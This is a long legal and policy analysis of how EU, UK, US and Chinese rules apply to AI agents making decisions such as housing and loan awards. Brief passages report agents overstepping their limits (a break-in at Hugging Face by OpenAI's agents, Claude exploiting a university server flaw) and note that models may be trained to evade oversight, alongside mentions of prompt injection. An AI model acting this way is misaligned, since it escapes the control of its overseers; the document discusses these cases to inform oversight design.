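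Airports measure screeners' vigilance directly. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert even when real threats are rare, and it lets the airport measure what share of the inserted weapons they catch. The EDPS checklist recommends similar tests for people who supervise automated decisions, as long as the tests harm nobody.

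A housing office could do this cheaply by adding invented claims to the queue, some with an eviction notice buried in an email about rent, and counting how many its officers catch. If they caught nine in ten, the council would have good reason to rely on them for that kind of error. If they caught two in ten, it would need to give them fewer cases, show them the original emails or take the work back from the agent. The last option would follow the checklist, under which an organisation should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

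## What rights does a person have against an automated decision?

If an officer approves an agent's mistake, the applicant may be the only other person able to notice it. The main European law that helps her is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement, and lets people challenge the ones it permits. This rule is hard to apply to agents, because an agent may decide the outcome several steps before an officer clicks "approve".

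### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the effects are serious enough. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, breaks this into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree. Ending someone's benefit has a legal effect. Refusing an online loan also counts, according to the GDPR's preamble, even though it may leave the applicant's legal position unchanged.

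The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court reads the word broadly enough to cover calculating a credit score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, although its wording suggests a right that people must claim. An organisation that breaches it therefore acts unlawfully even if nobody complains.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give their own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The Court requires any national law that authorises such decisions to provide the same safeguards.

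A public housing office would usually need a law authorising the automated decision, because it has no contract with an applicant and consent means little if the alternative is going without help. A claim like the Thoms' depends on Mrs Thom's disability, so it also falls under Article 22's stricter rule for decisions based on sensitive data such as health. The office would need either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

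### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for its data on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

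The Court rejected that last argument. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

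The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, and this limit matters for agents. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal website, points out, the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. A bank that weighs the score against an applicant's salary and savings might fall outside the ruling. To prove otherwise, the applicant would need to know how the bank treats its other customers, which she is unlikely to find out.

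### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice of the EU considered explanations of automated decisions in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. According to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian phone company turned away a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. When CK asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

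An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. But on February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

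This makes sense, because the explanation is meant to help people contest the decision. CK could do little with a formula, but if she learned that one missed payment had made the difference, she could check whether she had missed it.

Under the same test, a housing office could not satisfy the Thoms by sending them the agent's log of 40 tool calls, because that is a detailed description of every step. A short letter written by the agent might also fail, since its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the result. The words "actually applied" should rule out such a letter, but the Thoms would have no way to tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

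The office could give the Thoms better evidence by repeatedly rerunning their case with their recorded income €100 a month lower. A single rerun would prove little, since a model's answers can vary from run to run. If 18 out of 20 runs produced an award instead of a refusal, the Thoms would know that the income figure was worth disputing. If the result kept changing when the office altered nothing, they would have an even better ground for complaint.

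The office, or the company that supplied the agent, might claim that such details are a trade secret. The Court held that an organisation making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

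### A refusal sent with one click

Suppose 200 households in an EU country, including the Thoms, apply to a housing office that has enough money for 50. An AI agent gathers evidence on each household and ranks all 200, placing the Thoms 61st. It then drafts refusals for the bottom 150. An officer sees a list of the drafts and clicks once, and the agent sends the letters.

The refusal letter is the obvious candidate for the decision, since the Thoms had lost nothing until the agent sent it. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. An officer who refuses 150 households with one click, without opening a file, has made a token gesture. So although the office will say that the officer made the decision, it was solely automated, and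 it was illegal unless a law authorised it.

Now suppose that the officer checks the sums in each draft, reads the evidence and approves the refusals one at a time. The Thoms lost because 50 other households ranked above them. Although a person has now considered their refusal, she can't judge whether they belonged in 61st place or 48th without comparing their file with the others. If she accepts the ranking as given, it has determined the outcome, much as SCHUFA's score did.

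A court is less certain to agree. SCHUFA involved a scoring company, a lender and an applicant, and the Court reasoned partly that the lender could not explain a score it had not produced. The housing office both ranks and refuses applicants, so it can be made to explain both steps. But the Court was also concerned that organisations could avoid Article 22 by calling the automated step mere preparation, and that concern applies equally to the housing office. It seems the more important reason, because the applicant is in the same position whether one organisation or two are involved in the refusal.

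The right is easiest to lose at the start, while the agent is gathering evidence. The agent might email the Thoms at an old address to ask for proof of rent, get no reply and mark their application incomplete. They would then never be ranked or seen by the officer, and nobody would send them a refusal. Being marked incomplete would affect them as seriously as a refusal, and the word "measure" in the preamble may be broad enough to cover it. But the Thoms would probably think they were still waiting for a decision. If the agent read about their eviction notice and did nothing, that would be even harder to challenge, because it is difficult to say what the agent decided.

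The protections tied to Article 22 also apply all together or not at all. If the officer's review was meaningful and the ranking does not count as a decision, the Thoms lose the right to human intervention, the right to contest the refusal and the special right to an explanation. They can still ask for a copy of their data and use whatever appeal national law offers. An office that openly automates its refusals therefore owes applicants more than one that adds an officer with little time to think, even though that officer may leave applicants no better off.

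The office holds the evidence of whether an officer reviewed a case before she clicked. Its system can record how long she had each file open, which documents she read and how often she changed the result. A low rate of changes proves little by itself, but ten seconds on a 30-page file would be hard to explain.

### How the law is changing

Legislators are revising these rules in different directions. Britain has made it easier to automate decisions, the EU is considering a smaller change, and two American states are about to start applying their own rules. The table shows the laws as of December 2026 and how each would treat a refusal like the Thoms'.

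| Law | Status | Which decisions it covers | A refusal approved by an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | In force, with amendments under negotiation | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Covered if the review was a token gesture, or if the ranking counts as the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force since February 5, 2026 | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Covered if the review was a token gesture |
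| California's regulations on automated decision-making technology | In effect since January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with these duties | Significant decisions by businesses in which technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | Covered if the reviewer did not analyse the output or could not change the result |
| Colorado's revised law | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Important decisions that technology materially influences | Probably covered even if the reviewer read the file |

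The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. An organisation no longer has to fit a fully automated decision into one of the three exceptions, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must tell people about significant decisions of this kind, and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

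The old restrictions largely survive for sensitive data, and they would apply to the Thoms in England, where they actually live. Their claim relies on Mrs Thom's disability, so the council could fully automate the decision only with explicit consent, or with legal authority and a substantial public interest. A family with the same rent and income but no health problems could get a fully automated decision under the looser rule. The difference is defensible as protection for sensitive data, but losing a home is equally serious for both families.

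The European Commission proposed the EU's change on November 19, 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 with a statement of when organisations may automate decisions. It also wanted the contract exception to apply even if a person could have made the decision. Customers can now object that a lender with loan officers has no need to leave the decision to software, and the second change would weaken that objection.

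EU member governments, which negotiate through the Council, were wary. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). By May, the draft had moved partway back towards those changes. The Council of the EU's compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the language of a right, but its preamble still said that an organisation may fully automate a decision even if a human could make it.

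The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main changes to the GDPR, and Article 22 is not among them. This suggests that the Council does not want a major rewrite of that article, although small changes to the wording could still matter. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a June draft from two of Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft had proposed. The present Article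 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a law and it takes effect.

Another part of the package could affect explanations. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse data requests from people who abuse the right for "purposes other than the protection of their data". An organisation might have used that to refuse an applicant who wanted her file to win an appeal. The Council's version is narrower. According to the *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the organisation would have to show "an abusive intention", for example that someone had sent many near-identical requests only to cause harm.

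California's regulations define human involvement more precisely than Article 22. The person involved must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules cover decisions about housing, lending, jobs, education and healthcare, but only by businesses above a certain size, so they would apply to a large private landlord but not to a public housing office. The business must tell people before it uses the technology on them and, if they ask, explain how it was used in their case. They can also opt out, but a business generally doesn't have to offer that choice if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

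Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it and then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one on automated decisions. The new law applies when technology materially influenced a decision. This test works better for AI agents because an applicant would not have to prove that an officer's review was not a real one. After an unfavourable decision, people can expect an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and a way to ask for human review. However, the law also covers many decisions that a person made carefully, and a small business may struggle to tell which of its tools had a material influence.

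### Whether people can use these rights

Critics of individual rights argue that these rights help only people who know that software made a decision about them and have the time to fight it. The two leading European cases bear this out, since both took longer than a family facing eviction could wait. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the Court ruled in December 2023, after which the German court still had to decide her case. CK won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it on the grounds that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. More than five years later, she was still in court over an explanation for losing a €10 phone contract.

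There seem to be no published figures on how often people use Article 22. The closest useful figures come from American health insurance, though the decisions were not necessarily automated. KFF found that when Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, refused treatment requests in 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed probably included a smaller share of mistakes. But given how often appeals succeeded, many of the unappealed refusals were probably wrong too.

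If 15 of the housing office's 150 refusals were wrong and 12% of those 15 households contested them, fewer than two would appeal. The households most likely to appeal might be those with a lawyer or a confident friend, while those in the worst trouble did not appeal. Because the office can help only 50 households, it would have to either find more money for each successful appeal or take an award from a family that had no part in the appeal.

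Telling people about automated decisions can fix some of this. An applicant can't contest a decision she doesn't know about, so the duty in Britain and Colorado to inform her after the decision is more useful than a general notice on a website. California's notice before the decision helps her choose, but she may have forgotten it by the time the refusal arrives. The Thoms would receive none of these notices if the agent had marked their file incomplete, unless the office treated a lapsed application as a refusal.

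The critics are right that individual complaints can't be the main check on a system that handles thousands of cases, but Article 22 does not depend entirely on complaints. Because it is a prohibition, a data protection authority can investigate an office before any applicant objects, and the GDPR allows non-profit groups to bring complaints for people who ask them to. One person who persists with a case can also change the rules for others, as OQ did for people whose lenders rely on credit scores.

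A successful challenge can expose a fault that affected many other applicants. If the Thoms found that the agent had counted a disability benefit as ordinary income, it would probably have made the same mistake with other disabled applicants. Article 22 entitles the Thoms to contest their own refusal, but it does not itself require the office to reopen the other cases.

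## How well does the EU AI Act fit agents?

The right to contest an automated decision can help the Thoms only after a housing office has refused them. The EU's AI Act is meant to act earlier by making companies address an AI system's risks before they sell it. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before companies were selling agents built on language models, and the Act does not define an agent. The main legal studies agree that it covers agents, but they disagree about whether its requirements work for agents.

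### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act is part of EU product-safety law, which also covers toys, machinery and medical devices. As Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the rules for an AI system depend on its use, not its design. An agent that summarises meeting notes has to meet only transparency rules, but an agent with the same model and tools that screens job applicants has to meet the Act's most demanding requirements.

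The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation. Most of its other duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a sensitive use in one of eight areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement, the courts and access to public benefits.

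An agent that decides housing claims falls into the last of those areas. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow preparatory task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. An agent that ranks the Thoms by their income and health is profiling them, so the office could not avoid the rules by describing the ranking as preparatory. Dividing the claim among several agents probably wouldn't avoid them either. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft guidelines cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

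### When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk

Classification is harder when a company sells an agent for general office work. Suppose a housing office buys one to draft letters, and an officer then asks it to rank 200 applicants. Because the provider intended the agent for office work, it may not have counted as high-risk under the Act when the housing office bought it.

Article 25 deals with part of this problem. If the office changes the agent's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the office takes on the legal duties of a provider. Under an amendment that EU lawmakers adopted in June 2026, the original company must then supply technical documentation, describe the agent's known failures and give the office access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the company doesn't have to do any of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its agent to a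 high-risk use. An office that ignored the warning would have all of a provider's duties without the information it needed to carry them out.

Companies therefore have a reason to write such warnings, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) would make them harder to rely on. The guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertised its agent to benefits offices could not avoid the high-risk category by forbidding benefits decisions in the small print. If it excluded those decisions consistently, its agent could stay outside that category even if some customers used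 it to make them.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them anyway. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

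In most cases the provider classifies its own system, and the right classification is often unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the Act's final text, but similar doubts remain. For example, it is uncertain whether a company that uses an agent to train its staff counts as a vocational training institution, which would make the agent high-risk.

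### Who has which duties

The Act divides responsibility among the company that trains the model, the company that builds the agent and the organisation that uses it. One organisation can have more than one of these roles.

| Role | In the housing example | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the language model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
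| System provider | The company that built the claims agent | Manage risks, test accuracy, make logging and human oversight possible, register the system | From December 2, 2027 |
| Deployer | The housing office | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the agent, keep its logs | From December 2, 2027 |

Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI privately, so Mrs Thom would have no duties under the Act if she asked her own agent to fill in the application.

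The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses this risk, and the Commission can designate others based partly on their autonomy and use of tools. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. It requires them to examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. By mid-2026, 24 companies had signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while Meta had refused.

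The code suits agents better than most of the Act does. Companies have to test a model with the tools and scaffolding it might be used with, allow a safety margin for what the tests miss, and bring in outside evaluators. A company that followed the code would have good reason to look for the kind of break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face. But the code lets companies choose the measures they consider appropriate, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that it offers little guidance on how to stop an agent. Unfair decisions are also not among its four listed risks, so it would do little for a family whose claim an agent had wrongly refused.

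The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the code as requiring companies to assign four responsibilities for these risks internally: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, overseeing it, and providing assurance. Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

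### Accuracy without a right answer

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that was measured. Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy needs a standard for judging an answer right or wrong. Their example is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. If a provider claimed 95% accuracy on cases like the Smiths', whose daughter was partway through her exams, the figure would mean only that the agent usually agreed with whoever wrote the test's answers.

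This objection applies to the size of an award but not to steps where the agent only applies a rule, such as checking that the Thoms receive the right benefit. A provider could report the agent's accuracy on those steps, how often it makes the same award when it handles the same file again, and how many eviction notices it catches when testers hide them in emails. These figures wouldn't prove that an award was right, but a housing office would learn more from them than from a single accuracy figure.

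Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the consistency requirement adds much, because evaluators usually measure how much accuracy varies over time. But the Act does not define consistency, so a provider or standards body could adopt a more useful measure.

Article 15 also requires robustness, which fits agents better because it concerns how a system copes with faults and changing conditions. The Act's examples are mostly technical, such as backup systems and plans for failing safely. These measures would not have prevented Claude from exploiting a flaw in a university's server to finish its calculations, because nothing had broken down. Article 9 partly covers this by making providers review risks throughout a system's life, but only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or by giving deployers information.

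### Oversight and the stop button

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and use a stop button or something similar to halt the system "in a safe state". The article also mentions automation bias.

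Gardhouse and colleagues consider some of this unrealistic for agents, because an agent may work too fast for a person to follow and some of its actions leave no safe state to return to. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance. In a shorter article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) add that Article 14 relies mainly on human attention, but that controlling agents also requires automated logs and software that detects unusual behaviour.

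Nannini and colleagues read the same article more flexibly. It requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a person need not approve every step. The provider's risk assessment determines how much oversight each action needs. The agent could look up the Thoms' benefit records by itself, with an auditor checking later, but it might need approval before sending a letter that can't be recalled.

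To save time, Nannini and colleagues suggest that the software should pause only the steps that depend on the approval. While an officer considered the letter to the landlord, for instance, the agent could keep adding up the family's income. They also warn that telling a model to accept oversight is not enough, because its training may have rewarded it for evading oversight. The limits have to be in software the model cannot override.

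This is the more convincing interpretation of Article 14. A stop button can satisfy the article without reversing what the agent has already done, provided the agent must wait for approval before doing anything irreversible. But approval covers only the actions the agent proposes, so it would not reveal that the agent had overlooked Mrs Thom's eviction notice.

### What the deployer has to do

A provider can build oversight into the agent or tell the deployer how to oversee it. Gardhouse and colleagues think the second option is weak, because the Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out the oversight that providers have designed. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear.

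The size of this gap depends on the instructions. If they require an officer to read the original emails before approving a refusal and to handle no more than 60 cases a day, an office that gave one officer 1,000 approvals a day would plainly not be following them. Article 26 also lets deployers decide how to implement the provider's oversight measures, which suggests that they must implement them.

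But if the instructions call only for "appropriate human review", the office could appoint a trained officer, allow her 29 seconds for each action and say it had complied. Providers have a commercial reason to prefer vague instructions, since an agent that needs ten officers to supervise it is harder to sell. A regulator could do a lot to prevent such cursory review by refusing to accept vague instructions.

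Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. A housing office would have to say who might be harmed, how, and what it would do about it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that deployers carry out this assessment once or periodically, although an agent's behaviour may change afterwards.

### Chains of systems with no single provider

The office's agent may combine one company's model with another's scaffolding, an email service, a benefits database and a program that reads scanned documents. The Act gives duties to the companies behind the model and the agent, but the makers of the tools are often neither model providers nor system providers. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information and help with risks. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the rules for general-purpose models, may publish voluntary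 template terms for these contracts.

Companies with duties under the Act may still not learn how the model inside an agent tends to fail. The Act requires model providers to give companies that build on their models a "good understanding" of what the models can and cannot do. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, a model provider might offer only general warnings, and the Act gives the agent's provider few ways to demand more.

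The division also makes failures harder to investigate. Providers must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system or model. If the Thoms lost their home, the cause might be a combination of a misread email, an outdated address in the database and an officer with too little time. Each company could truthfully say that its own part had worked as designed.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should concentrate on the software that coordinates agents. This would suit a housing office that runs several agents through one system. It would be less useful when the office's agent negotiates with a landlord's agent, because neither side controls the whole exchange.

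### Do agents need a category of their own?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. The Commission describes its thinking as "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues agree that the definitions are sufficient. They regard the absence of a separate category for agents as deliberate, since a definition based on today's designs would soon need updating.

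Gardhouse and colleagues also accept that the Act covers most agents, so they have no real disagreement with the Commission about coverage. They object that the Act does not fit agents well. They disagree with Nannini and colleagues about what should happen when an agent cannot meet a requirement.

An agent's behaviour may change after its provider has tested it, for example because the agent keeps memories from one case to the next or finds a new way to combine its tools. The Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", a concept from product law that suits a single event, such as a software update, better than changes like these. Nannini and colleagues do not count planned behaviour, such as choosing from a fixed list of tools, as a modification. Further training on new cases might count, and gradual, unplanned change is the hardest to classify.

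They propose that providers record the agent's tools, memory and permissions at regular intervals and compare its behaviour with the original tests. They conclude that a provider that cannot detect such changes cannot lawfully sell the agent for a high-risk use. They present this as current law, but they wrote in April, before lawmakers postponed the requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues see the same problem as a sign that the Act is too closely tied to fixed products. They want regulators to pay more attention to the tools and permissions an agent has when in use, and to monitor it continuously.

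Nannini and colleagues have the stronger argument about high-risk uses. A safety rule can be sound even if some products fail it, and a provider that cannot tell how its agent has changed should not sell it to decide who gets housing. But their argument depends on someone noticing when a product fails, and in most cases the Act lets providers assess their own systems. They also write mainly for providers, so they say less about deployers that neglect oversight. They themselves call the mismatch between one-off product changes and constantly adapting agents "the deepest structural tension" in the framework.

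The two sides also differ on security. Article 15 lists attacks that providers must guard against, and Gardhouse and Oueslati say the list reflects older threats rather than prompt injection. Nannini and colleagues argue that the article's general duty to resist manipulation already requires providers to restrict an agent's permissions outside the model. The list includes inputs designed to make a model err, which seems broad enough to cover instructions hidden in an email. But the Act lacks detail about how providers should prevent such attacks.

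Both groups look to technical standards for that detail. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how human oversight applies to agents, how to measure accuracy on open-ended tasks, and how to manage personal data that an agent collects as it works.

### What applies now and what has been delayed

Technical standards turn the Act's broad requirements into methods that companies can follow. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. Europe's standards bodies fell behind and were not expected to finish until the last quarter of 2026, a main reason lawmakers approved a delay in June to the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for standalone high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026, now begin on December 2, 2027. Those for high-risk systems built into regulated products begin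 on August 2, 2028.

Europe's data protection authorities had objected to the delay in January, when it was still a proposal. Mondaq reports that, because AI was developing so quickly, they asked lawmakers to keep delays short and to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. They also opposed dropping organisations' duty to teach staff about AI and the requirement to register systems that providers consider low-risk. Lawmakers met some of these concerns. Most transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026, and organisations still have to support their staff's understanding of AI.

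Lawmakers could have postponed only the duties that depended on the missing technical standards and kept the rest on schedule. The case for waiting was reasonable, because without standards a company could spend heavily on testing an agent and then learn that the authorities expected a different test. But a housing office doesn't need a technical standard to appoint a competent overseer, keep the agent's logs or suspend it when something goes seriously wrong.

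The rules already in force include the bans and the duties of model providers. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had powers to demand access to the most powerful models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had wanted 100 in the unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. METR, which focuses on the risks of agents, employs about 30 people. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but the AI Office will supervise agents made by the same company as their model. In mid-2026, many countries were still deciding how to staff their national authorities.

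The transparency rules are the part of the Act the Thoms would be most likely to notice today. If a system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is AI. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* reports that AI systems already on the market before August had until December 2 to meet a related duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

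The transparency guidelines that the Commission published in July explicitly cover agents, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026), but the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI does not extend to systems that work in the background or communicate only with other machines. If the agent wrote to Mrs Thom and read her replies, she would have to be told in the first message that it was AI. But until December 2027, the Act does not require the office to tell her that an agent had also ranked her family 61st.

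## What do the United States, Britain and China require of agents?

The European Union has put most of its rules on high-stakes AI into a single law. The United States and Britain have no equivalent, and China regulates AI through several separate measures.

American and British rules differ in which companies they mainly apply to, as a small loan shows. Suppose Mrs Thom needs £2,000 for the deposit on a new home and asks an AI agent to find it. The agent reads her bank statements, compares lenders, fills in an application and sends it. The lender's own agent reads the application, asks for a missing payslip and approves or refuses the loan. The companies involved are the developers that trained the agents' models, the company that offers Mrs Thom her agent, and the lender, which is a deployer. Most of the new American rules apply to the developers, while the British rules apply mainly to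 the lender and the company that offers Mrs Thom her agent.

### American rules for developers

American states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar plans from developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits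 begin in 2028.

These laws are binding, but they are mainly about disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also lists the ways this could happen, which include a model carrying out a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore covers some dangerous agents, but it is very unlikely to cover an unfair lending agent. Bad lending isn't on the list, and even if an agent persuaded 100,000 people to take $5,000 loans they could not repay, the loans would total $500 million, half the threshold.

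The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. On September 29, 2026, companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. No statute punishes a company for missing these deadlines, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about what they do.

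Congress is considering three proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer described on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to other people. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

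It makes sense to begin with developers because there are few of them, they know the most about how their models fail, and correcting one model can protect the customers of thousands of deployers. A bank that rents a model can't retrain it. But a developer doesn't decide whether a lender's agent can approve loans alone, how much it can lend or how many cases each officer must check. Such choices can contribute to failures, as overly broad permissions did in the Kiro outage at Amazon.

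### What American banks have to do

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank supervisors replaced 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. A footnote in the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not cover the agents that banks deploy.

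The guidance doesn't bind banks even on the subjects it covers, so this exclusion removes less protection than it might seem to. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, confirms that supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, and they tell banks in the footnote to choose suitable controls for the tools the guidance leaves out. A supervisor could therefore object to a reckless lending agent, but banks have no agreed account of how to run one carefully.

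Much of the guidance would have been useful for that. It describes testing a model before its first use, monitoring it afterwards and reassessing its risks when a bank gives it a new purpose. It recommends "effective challenge", which means review by experts with the knowledge to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. It also calls for banks to check models they buy, even if the vendor won't reveal the code.

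There is a technical case for writing separate guidance for agents. The current guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank can compare these estimates with what later happened, for example by counting how many borrowers with a given score missed payments. An agent's decision to ask for a payslip, or to stop asking, is not an estimate and has no later outcome to compare it with. The agencies may write separate guidance, as KPMG (2026) reports that they plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agentic AI.

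For now, the guidance can cover only part of a loan decision. If a lender's agent misreads an income of $1,400 a month as $2,400 and passes it to a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. Because the guidance treats poor-quality inputs as a source of model risk, a careful bank would check where the figure came from. But a bank that tested only the score could miss the mistake, since the score may be accurate for somebody who earns $2,400.

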